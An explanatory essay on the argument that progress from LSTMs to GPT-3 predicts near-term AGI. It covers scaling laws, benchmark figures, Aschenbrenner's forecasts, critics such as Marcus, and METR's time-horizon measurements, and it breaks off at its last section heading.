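# Predicting AGI from the progress between LSTMs and GPT-3: the extrapolation argument and its critics

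## From LSTMs to GPT-3: what improved between 2015 and 2020

Language models, which are computer programs that predict text, improved a great deal between about 2015 and 2020. In 2016 the best of them wrote single sentences that were mostly coherent. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020, wrote news articles that people had trouble telling from human work. Many observers projected this pace forward and concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, was only a few years away. This method, called trend extrapolation, fits a curve to past values of some measure and extends it to predict future values.

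People who extrapolate from the progress made between 2015 and 2020 often treat three claims as one: that test scores will keep rising, that rising scores show growing general intelligence, and that AGI will arrive by a given date. Someone can believe that scores will keep rising but doubt that they measure intelligence, or believe both and still not know when AGI will arrive.

### What a language model does

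A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. After "The cat sat on the", a decent model puts a high probability on "mat" and next to none on "because". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

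To write text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that actually came next get more probability, which requires no human labelling. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

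The usual score is the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a real text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/20 every time has a loss of −ln(1/20), or about 3.00, and a perplexity of 20. It does as well as someone guessing at random among 20 equally likely tokens. Real models give some tokens much higher probabilities than others, but the calculation is the same. Probabilities of 1/2 at one token and 1/200 at the next also give a perplexity of 20.

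The same improvement looks bigger in perplexity than in loss. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a large test set of news sentences, with a baseline perplexity of 67.6. The best combination of methods in the paper cut perplexity by 35% but loss by only 10%.

The size of a drop in loss is also a poor guide to how much improvement a reader notices. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives rough figures in bits per character, which is the loss per character in base-2 logarithms. Random guessing scores 8 bits. A model that has learned only how common each letter is scores around 5 and writes gibberish. At 3 to 4 bits, it spells words correctly but makes no sense. Near 2 bits, its sentences start to mean something, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they pass for human writing for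 a few sentences at a time. After that, even improvements that are obvious to a reader lower the loss very little. Always choosing the right pronoun for "Janelle", where a weaker model guesses, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character. These figures illustrate why a small drop in loss can matter, but they are not measurements.

### How an LSTM reads, and what the transformer changed

Until about 2017 the leading design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads one token at a time and after each one updates its state, a list of numbers. Learned gates control how much of the old state survives, and the network makes its next prediction from the state alone. The state has a fixed length however long the text is, so everything read so far has to fit into one vector, which is how *Compositional Attention* (2021) describes recurrent networks in general. LSTMs are also slow,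 because each step has to wait for the previous one to finish. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) notes this bottleneck in both training and use.

*N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) reports that an LSTM limited to windows of about 13 words performed nearly as well as an unrestricted one on the One Billion Word dataset. This is only partly evidence that the LSTM had a short memory, because the makers of the dataset had shuffled its sentences, leaving little outside the current sentence worth remembering.

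In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) built LSTMs as large as would fit into the memory of a graphics processor, and got their best results by training for three weeks on 32 of these processors. Their best single model lowered the record perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0, and combining ten LSTMs with an older type of model lowered it to 23.7. The sample sentences in the paper are grammatical and read like news copy, though they don't always make sense, as when 800 people gather at "Hever Castle on Long Beach". The best LSTMs were fluent within a sentence, so their popular reputation as barely coherent is a little unfair. But the benchmark's sentences were shuffled, so a model trained on them couldn't learn to connect one sentence to the next.

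*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped the LSTM's step-by-step state. Each position in the text computes a weight for every other position available to it, then combines the information from those positions according to the weights. In a language model the available positions are the earlier ones, so word 500 can draw on word 3 directly instead of relying on a state that has been updated 497 times since. Training is also faster because the whole passage is already there and the hardware can process all its positions at once, though the model still generates new text one token at a time. The transformer beat the best previous English-to-German translation systems with significantly less training time.

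It is harder to say how much of the later progress came from the transformer. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) presented the model now known as GPT-1, a transformer trained to predict text from some 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of each task. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score over eight tasks from 74.7 to 69.1. Keeping the transformer but skipping the training on books lowered it to 59.9. This suggests that the training on books mattered more than the architecture, though the LSTM comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve. Branwen suspects that recurrent networks would have made the same progress, but with much more computation.

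### The record from 2016 to 2020

OpenAI followed GPT-1 with two larger models of nearly the same design. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described GPT-2, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3. The figures below come from the four papers.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Perplexity | Had the model trained on that dataset? |
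|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single LSTM | 2016 | 1.04 billion | 30.0 on One Billion Word | Yes |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 18.4 on BooksCorpus | Yes |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 42.2 on One Billion Word; 35.8 on Penn Treebank | No |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 20.5 on Penn Treebank | No |

The figures in the perplexity column don't form a trend, because they come from different datasets and use different units. The LSTM's figure is per word, while GPT-1's is per token, which is often only part of a word. The largest difference is in the test conditions. On One Billion Word, GPT-2 did clearly worse than an LSTM three years older and a third smaller, but the LSTM had trained on that dataset and GPT-2 had not. Radford and colleagues also blamed the shuffling of the dataset's sentences, which removes the long-range structure that a transformer can exploit. Brown and colleagues didn't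 test GPT-3 on One Billion Word because a large part of it was in GPT-3's training data. So no single test in these papers covers both the LSTM and GPT-3.

A fairer series starts in 2018. For the GPT-2 paper, OpenAI trained four sizes of model on the same web pages, and the smallest matched GPT-1 in size and design. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text from before the modern internet, that smallest model had a perplexity of 65.9, GPT-2 had 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5, all without training on the collection. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when a human would need at least 50 tokens of context to do so. The smallest model scored 46.0%, GPT-2 63.2% and GPT-3 76.2%. GPT-2's score partly reflects a filter that removed unlikely final words, without which it scored 52.7%. These gains are large, and the main change between the models was scale, although GPT-3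 also trained on a larger and more varied body of text.

In the parameter column, the LSTM is about nine times the size of GPT-1 because of its large output layer. Some 820 million of its parameters were in that layer, which scored a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words. The recurrent layers, which processed the text, had only about 150 million.

### Few-shot prompting, and what GPT-3 could do

GPT-1 needed fine-tuning for each new task. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning. For instance, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article and took what the model wrote next as a summary. The output looked like a summary, but it scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

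Few-shot prompting specifies the task more fully by including solved examples in the prompt. The user might write several English sentences with their French translations, then add an untranslated sentence for the model to complete. The model's parameters do not change. GPT-3's prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, classes all three as in-context learning.

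LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, shows why examples help. Without them, nothing in the prompt indicates that the next word must be the last, so a model often gives a reasonable word that continues the sentence. Several solved examples make the requirement clear and raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, although a single example lowered it slightly.

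Prompting also makes comparisons with earlier models tricky. On Story Cloze, where the task is to choose the right ending for a short story, GPT-1 scored 86.5% and GPT-3 scored 87.7%, a gain of about one point from a model 1,500 times the size. But GPT-1 had been fine-tuned on the task, while GPT-3 was given 70 examples in a prompt. The advance was that GPT-3 didn't need the extra training. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

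In 2020 GPT-3 answered 71.2% of TriviaQA questions from memory, against 60.5% for the best fine-tuned model also answering from memory. It could do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and use an invented word correctly after reading its definition. On Natural Questions, a harder set of factual questions, it scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt, up from GPT-2's 4.1% but below a fine-tuned model's 36.6%. It struggled with ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and with the reading-comprehension sets RACE and QuAC. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that specialised models also outperformed GPT-3 on SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two other language tests.

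Some of these scores may also be inflated because GPT-3's training data included some of the test questions. OpenAI tried to remove them, but a bug in the filter let some through, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that the leak made little difference on most tests, and they withheld or marked the results where they thought it might have.

People at the time were struck that performance was still improving as models grew. Some researchers had noticed that doubling model size to 17 billion parameters raised the best LAMBADA score by only 1.5 points, and they argued that adding hardware and data was the wrong approach. GPT-3 then raised the score by 8 points with no examples in the prompt and by 18 with them. Several participants in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) expected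 the trends to continue well past GPT-3's size. Branwen, who had expected the gains to slow by then, thought that the standard benchmarks missed most of what was new, such as the model's humour and range.

### Exponentials, S-curves and the logarithmic axis

Arguments about where such a trend leads mostly come down to two shapes. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time: y = a·bᵗ. An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling L:

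y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Well before the midpoint t₀, the S-curve is almost exactly an exponential. With a ceiling of 100, the S-curve is at 0.99 when the matching exponential is at 1, at 9.1 when the exponential is at 10, and at 50 when the exponential is at 100. From there the S-curve flattens while the exponential keeps growing.

Exponentials are hard to read on an ordinary chart. If a bar 175 millimetres tall represents GPT-3's parameter count, GPT-2's bar is 1.5 millimetres tall and GPT-1's is about a tenth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log y = log a + t·log b. Each unit of time adds log b, so the exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. An S-curve on the same axis starts out straight and then flattens.

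The first three GPT models appeared in June 2018, February 2019 and May 2020. Their parameter counts grew 13-fold in the first 8 months and about 113-fold in the next 15. On a logarithmic axis, the three points lie almost exactly on a line, with a tenfold increase roughly every seven months. This close fit means very little, because it rests on three models from one company. Extended back to February 2016, the line gives a model of some 15,000 parameters, but Jozefowicz and colleagues had one with a billion at that time.

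Model size, an input, grew exponentially, but the scores did not. On Penn Treebank, the 13-fold increase in size to GPT-2 lowered the loss by 0.61, and the 113-fold increase to GPT-3 lowered it by another 0.56. Brown and colleagues found that loss followed a power law in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing compute. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten near the top whether or not the models are still improving.

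## The argument from recent progress to near-term AGI, premise by premise

A power law that links loss to compute contains no dates and no point marked "AGI". Anyone who reasons from GPT-3's progress to AGI within a few years has to add several assumptions. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Measured ability has risen fast and regularly.
2. The curve will keep its shape.
3. The methods and resources that produced the rise will keep coming.
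4. The measure tracks general intelligence.
5. AGI lies at a known point on the scale, a few years further along the line.

Therefore AGI is near.

In conversation, people tend to state only premise 1 and the conclusion. But premises 1 to 3 establish only that scores will rise. The argument needs premise 4 to get from higher scores to intelligence, and premise 5 to get a date. Premise 3 is needed because the trend continues only if somebody pays for larger computers, finds more text and invents fixes for whatever stops working.

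If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows, but doubts about the individual premises compound. If someone accepts premise 1 outright and gives each of the other four an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The probability that AGI is near could be higher, because AGI could also arrive soon in some way that the argument doesn't describe. The essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022) warns that multiplying probabilities like this easily gives a result too low to be useful.

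### Three versions of the argument

People make the argument in three ways. The loosest relies on an impression of how much more models can do now than they could five years ago. A projection over calendar time plots some measure of ability against the date and extends the line. A projection over compute plots ability against training compute, so it also needs a forecast of how fast compute will grow to give a date.

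*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* rests mostly on its author's impressions, though careful ones. The author recalls that in about 2008 a guess for AGI would have been 2080 or 2090, and a guess for something like GPT-3 would have been 2060 or 2070. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, moved the author's median date for AGI to about 2050. GPT-3 and the models of the next two years moved it to about 2030. The author was impressed by how much GPT-3 did within tight limits. It uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, so it can't divide arbitrarily large numbers in one step, but it writes working code. The author took this as a sign that much of what people call intelligence is simpler than it looks.

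People who are repeatedly surprised by how fast AI progresses should suspect their model of the field and move their AGI forecasts earlier. This is better reasoning than assuming that progress will stay fast because it has been fast. But the surprises show only that the old forecasts were too late, not by how much, so a forecast of 2080 could move to 2060 as easily as to 2030.

The author fills this gap with other evidence. For premise 3, the essay cites the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which grew about 25-fold, from $151 million in one quarter of 2016 to $3.8 billion in one quarter of 2022. For premise 2, the author notes that researchers still make large gains from hunches, which would be surprising in a field past the midpoint of an S-curve. The author doesn't expect existing transformers to reach AGI, and describes the probabilities as a snapshot of intuitions.

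Another essay, *Images and words*, written about four years after GPT-1, agrees that progress has been fast and expects useful applications of GPT-style models within a few years, but rejects the conclusion that AGI is therefore close. Both essays share the impression of fast progress, so that impression alone cannot settle which is right.

The result of a projection over calendar time depends heavily on how progress is measured, though the method looks more rigorous. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) counted ground-breaking results. Its best candidate was AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, and it found nothing comparable in the more than two years that followed. Extrapolating from that rate, it put the probability of AGI within ten years at 1 to 2% at most. A commenter extrapolated from the same period using performance on individual tasks. He judged that almost all the gains had come in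 the previous ten years, and put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20% or more.

Part of the gap comes from their definitions. The post defined AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, while the commenter required roughly human-level performance on nearly all precisely specified tasks. The rest is a disagreement about premise 4. Another commenter objected that the hardest part of AGI may be getting many separate skills to work together, so a system could pass many task benchmarks without getting much closer to AGI. Both sides were extrapolating, so appealing to the trend couldn't settle their disagreement.

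The projection over compute has a firmer base, because a bigger training run plausibly causes a better model and the passing of a year does not. *The Scaling Hypothesis* works one through. Brown and colleagues had fitted the loss L to the training compute C with the formula

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is in petaflop/s-days (one of these is 10¹⁵ operations per second, kept up for a day). Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), which is about 0.90. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Branwen extended the line to an imagined successor with 1,000 times the compute and got 1.24, a drop of 28%.

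Branwen compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which by the essay's figures had halved the loss, from 3.3. The comparison appears to mix units, because the 3.3 is in base-2 logarithms and the formula uses natural ones. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 is a loss of 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter, to 1.73. This correction slightly strengthens the case for scaling. If losses on different collections of text can be compared, the projected step would be about as large as the last one instead of much smaller.

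Branwen said he didn't know what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, and that apparently nobody else did either.

The essay's one fixed reference point is human performance, which is about 0.7 bits per character when people guess the next character of English text. Branwen argues that a model which predicted every text as well as a person would have to understand whatever the person understands. As far as Branwen could tell, the imagined successor would still fall short of that. Branwen had also long found this argument unconvincing, too much like a magic trick, and worried that reaching the human level might take more text than exists, an absurdly large model or a different architecture. GPT-3 eased these doubts without removing them. For dates, Branwen relies on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1998 that hardware to rival a human brain would become affordable in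 the 2020s. Branwen leaves open whether that decade would bring "sigmoid or singularity".

### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

The best-known version of the argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), is more confident. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and adds that believing this only requires believing in straight lines on a graph. Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024 and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

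The headline version runs over calendar time. In four years, GPT-2 to GPT-4 went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, so by the end of 2027 we should expect another jump of the same size. The calculation underneath runs over compute, which Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

- From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, which is about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude.
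- Better algorithms contributed another 1 to 2 orders. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the compute counts as one order.
- The total is 4.5 to 6 orders of what he calls effective compute.
- Compute and algorithms are each improving by about half an order a year. He expects 3 to 6 more orders by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5.

Growth of two half-orders of magnitude a year adds up to 4 orders over four years, so his best guess of 5 is somewhat above his own trend lines. The guess fits them if the period starts in 2022, when OpenAI says it finished the main training of GPT-4.

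Aschenbrenner calls the third ingredient "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools, a longer working memory or time to reason step by step before it answers. He thinks unhobbling will turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues, but admits that it is hard to put on the same scale as compute and algorithms. This matters for the claim about straight lines, because the forecast of an AI co-worker depends heavily on the one ingredient that isn't on the graph.

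Premises 4 and 5 rest on the comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner himself calls difficult and flawed. Effective compute is a number, but "smart high-schooler" is a label he gave GPT-4 after seeing what it could do, and the label for the next model is a guess. He also likens AI progress to a child growing up at three times the normal speed, who has just finished high school and will soon take your job. But people don't make a second preschool-to-high-school leap in the dozen years after they leave school. If the comparison suggests anything about the next step, it could just as well be a slowdown.

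He hedges more than his slogans suggest. He saw a very real chance that progress would stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on, although he expected them to find a way around it. He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he allows that robotics might take longer.

He also argues that our uncertainty about AGI should be spread over orders of magnitude of compute, not over years. In the 2030s, the orders of magnitude will arrive much more slowly, because spending on a single training cluster can't go far beyond a trillion dollars and the easy gains in chip design will be gone. If AGI hasn't come within 5 to 10 years, he writes, it might be a long way out. His argument therefore gives a reason to lower one's expectations if the early 2030s pass without AGI. Extrapolating over calendar time gives no such reason,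 because it doesn't account for the slowdown.

Critics have mostly attacked his third premise. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* objects that he underestimates the limits on energy and data. He projects that the most advanced models of 2030 will draw 100 gigawatts, while a typical power plant delivers about one.

### What "nonsense" could mean

Someone who calls this way of reasoning nonsense could mean that the conclusion doesn't follow, that the evidence is weak, or that the phrase "the line reaches AGI" has no defined meaning. These complaints need different replies.

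One objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because past growth may not continue at the same rate. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, calls the mistake of assuming it will the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A newborn who weighs 7.5 pounds, doubles his weight in four months and keeps doubling at that rate will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds shortly after his thirteenth birthday, after about 40 doublings. Marcus has long argued against reliance on scale, most bluntly in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He has used the name against a forecast that the AI company Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030. According to a summary in Clawdbytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he has also applied it to AI progress, arguing that exponential growth always runs into limits on resources such as energy and computing power.

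In the baby's case, premise 2 fails. We know this because we know how premise 3 turns out. A baby's rapid growth comes from a biological programme that slows down, and we know when it slows from billions of earlier babies. Premise 1 holds because the weight gain was fast and regular, and premise 4 holds because a bathroom scale measures weight. The part of premise 5 that puts the target at a known point on the scale also holds.

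The joke shows that a steep curve isn't enough by itself. It can't show that the AI curve will bend soon, since nobody has seen an earlier AI industry mature. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes the general point with company revenues. If a fast-growing company kept growing at the same rate, it would eventually take over the world economy. We reject that forecast because we understand what would stop the growth, which we couldn't have learned from the chart. Anyone who forecasts that a curve will flatten should likewise explain what will flatten it, and roughly when.

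Marcus had raised a different objection in *The New Yorker* in 2012, when he wrote that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon, a line he later reused in a slide presentation. Height above the ground is a good measure of progress towards the moon, and the moon's distance is known. But no amount of work on ladders will get you there, while a rocket would. Applied to language models, this objection challenges premise 3 and leaves room for AGI by other means.

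Neither comparison addresses premise 4, where the AI argument is arguably weaker than extrapolating from the baby's growth chart. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* challenges this premise directly, arguing that transformers work mainly by interpolating between examples they have seen and have trouble finding theories that hold outside those examples. If so, scores could rise for years on tests that resemble the training data without producing a system that can do science.

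The usual reply is that later models have fixed specific failures that critics pointed out. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that Marcus published problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 got most of them right. He then published 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. This is a fair objection to treating today's failures as permanent. It supports premise 4 less than it seems to, because a list of solved problems is another test score, and the dispute is over how to interpret test scores.

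### How strong the evidence is

Critics who call the evidence weak accept that recent progress is some evidence for near-term AGI, but question how much. Evidence favours a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone in 2016 gave AGI within 15 years a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If progress like that from LSTMs to GPT-3 was twice as likely if AGI was near than if it was far, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. If it was ten times as likely, they become 10 to 9, or 53%. People who agree on what GPT-3 did can therefore still reach very different probabilities if they disagree about this ratio.

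The argument depends mainly on whether the years from 2015 to 2020 would have been much less eventful if AGI were 50 or 100 years away. *Thoughts on short timelines* reasons this way, arguing that if AGI were ten years off we would be seeing ground-breaking results all the time. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* applies the same reasoning to money. It grants that a surge in spending on AI chips proves nothing, but holds that such a surge is likelier if AGI is close. These are judgements about worlds that nobody can observe, so more benchmark results do little to resolve them.

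Researchers disagreed widely about AGI, even though they had seen the same progress that led others to expect it by 2030. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all picked at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. At some point in the conversation, 75% said that humanity would eventually build something like AGI. Of these, 32% named a date within 50 years and 40% a date between 50 and 200 years away, with some giving more than one answer. Another 22% of the interviewees thought it would never happen, and their most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to AGI.

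The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *Where AI predictions go wrong*, thought both sceptics and believers were too sure of themselves. Sceptics mock the extrapolation by comparing it to predicting a baby's future weight from its early growth. Piper reports that believers accuse sceptics of "playing the IEA game", a reference to the International Energy Agency, by repeatedly predicting that a trend is about to level out while it keeps rising. She came to think that there is no substitute for digging into the details, which for this argument means examining premises 3 and 4 instead of the curve.

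### Whether "the line reaches AGI" means anything

The complaint about meaning is the most serious of the three, because better data can't resolve it. Extending a trend line predicts only the quantity on the vertical axis. If that quantity is loss, the line will reach 1.24 at some amount of compute, but we can't tell whether 1.24 is AGI until somebody says what a model with that loss can do. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a joke by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in which extrapolation produces a precise but uninformative number. Extrapolating from GPT-3, he said, the answer to life, the universe and everything is 4.398 trillion parameters. That number is 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer a computer gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

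The complaint is a strong objection to the argument from impression, which has no scale at all, and to the projection of loss, unless one accepts that predicting text as well as a human amounts to general intelligence. It has less force against Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI, because people could check whether a system can fully do an AI researcher's job. But he extrapolates effective compute, which doesn't measure the ability to do a job, and he links the two only by comparing models with schoolchildren.

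### Doubting the argument without expecting late AGI

If the trend is a poor guide, AGI could arrive sooner or later than it suggests, so these complaints are not reasons to think that AGI is far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, puts little trust in smooth trend lines and disagrees about them with his fellow researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky granted in a late 2021 discussion with Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's, but he has still argued that AGI could arrive with little warning.

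In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) repeats a friend's summary of that argument, which is that even a few years before AGI exists, people will still be able to argue that it is far away. Irpan found this easy to believe, and recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was very probably impossible only a few years before he worked on the atomic bomb. Fermi had no upward trend in chain reactions to extrapolate, but this didn't make the bomb any further away.

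## Exponential or S-curve: what past data can say about the next years

Premise 2 of the argument is that the curve will keep its shape. Both sides expect exponential improvement in AI to end eventually, but they disagree about when growth will slow and whether a chart of past progress can show this in advance. If progress follows an S-curve, the chart gives very little warning of the slowdown until the curve is close to its midpoint.

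### Why early data cannot tell the curves apart

Every logistic curve y with a ceiling L has a matching exponential E, the path that growth would have taken with no ceiling. In the notation used earlier, E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)), and dividing one curve by the other gives

y / E = 1 / (1 + E/L) = 1 − y/L

The S-curve therefore falls below the exponential by the fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. The gap is 10% at 10% of the ceiling and 50% at the halfway point, so if our measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, we can't tell the curves apart before the halfway point.

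By the time the gap between an S-curve and an exponential is easy to see, much of the growth is over. When the S-curve is at 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential. It reaches its midpoint, 50% of the ceiling, in the time the exponential takes to double just over three times. A measure that doubles every four months can therefore be about a year from its midpoint when the gap is still only 10%.

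A long series of measurements helps, because the errors partly cancel and an analyst can look for a change in the growth rate. The growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − y/L), so it falls by the fraction of the ceiling reached. At a quarter of the ceiling, the doubling time is a third longer than at the start. Good data would show this slowdown, but the ceiling is much harder to estimate. If a measure now stands at 12, a ceiling of 1,200 lowers today's value by about 1% compared with an exponential, and a ceiling of 12,000 lowers it by about 0.1%. Using today's value to tell these ceilings apart would take a measurement accurate to better than 1%.

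### How METR measures a time horizon

Most test scores are useless for telling an exponential from an S-curve, because they stop at 100%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, wanted a measure with no maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where a task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it.

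1. People do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to work against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no usable time, somebody estimates one.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))), where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
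3. METR plots the logarithm of h against the release date for each record-setting model and draws the best straight line through the points. If ln h rises by b per day, the horizon doubles every (ln 2)/b days.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes. In METR's paper, 80% horizons are roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. With that ratio, the formula predicts that such a model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

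The logistic curve in step 2 describes how one model does on tasks of different lengths, so it isn't evidence for or against an S-curve in AI progress. METR models progress over the years only in step 3, where it fits an exponential.

A one-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, explains that models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

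### The answer depends on which years are fitted

The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025. On a narrower set of tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of this rate. The choice of years therefore seemed to matter little in these estimates, but it mattered in the new ones that METR (2026) published in January 2026, after enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228.

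| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the 2019 figure for the new tasks borrows their old scores.

These rates lead to very different forecasts. The best model in that table of results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Two years later, the horizon would be about 70 hours at the rate since 2019, about 255 hours at the rate since 2023 and about 1,600 hours at the rate since 2024. In 40-hour work weeks, that is less than two weeks, a little over six and forty. All three forecasts assume that growth stays exponential, so someone can accept premise 2 without knowing which one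 to believe.

Forecasters still have to choose a trend to extrapolate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because she knew that recent growth might be faster. The 89-day doubling time would have given roughly 120 hours. Within two months, she thought her forecast was much too low.

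The problem predates METR's chart. *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, a 2020 talk by Bergal, compared surveys that asked AI researchers how far their field had come towards human-level ability. The economist Robin Hanson asked people with at least 20 years in their subfields, who typically said that the last 20 years had covered 5 to 10% of the distance. Bergal estimated that this puts human-level AI 300 to 400 years away. A larger survey that included newer researchers gave about 36 years, though the answers from its participants with 20 years' experience implied about 140.

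Bergal suggested that AI had made little progress for a long time and then a lot very recently. Someone who extrapolates from the last 20 years averages the slow period with the fast one and concludes that human-level AI is far off, while someone who uses only the last five years concludes that it's pretty soon. People excited about the progress from LSTMs to GPT-3 were using the five-year window, but the data alone don't show that this was the right choice.

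A short window leaves out conditions that no longer apply, but it also rests on fewer models, so each measurement matters more. When METR updated its task collection, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the line between them steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

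The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

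GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 60 minutes in early 2025, so the best models crossed this easy stretch between those dates. That probably makes their progress in those years look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth after February 2025, when horizons were already past it.

### How precise the recent measurements are

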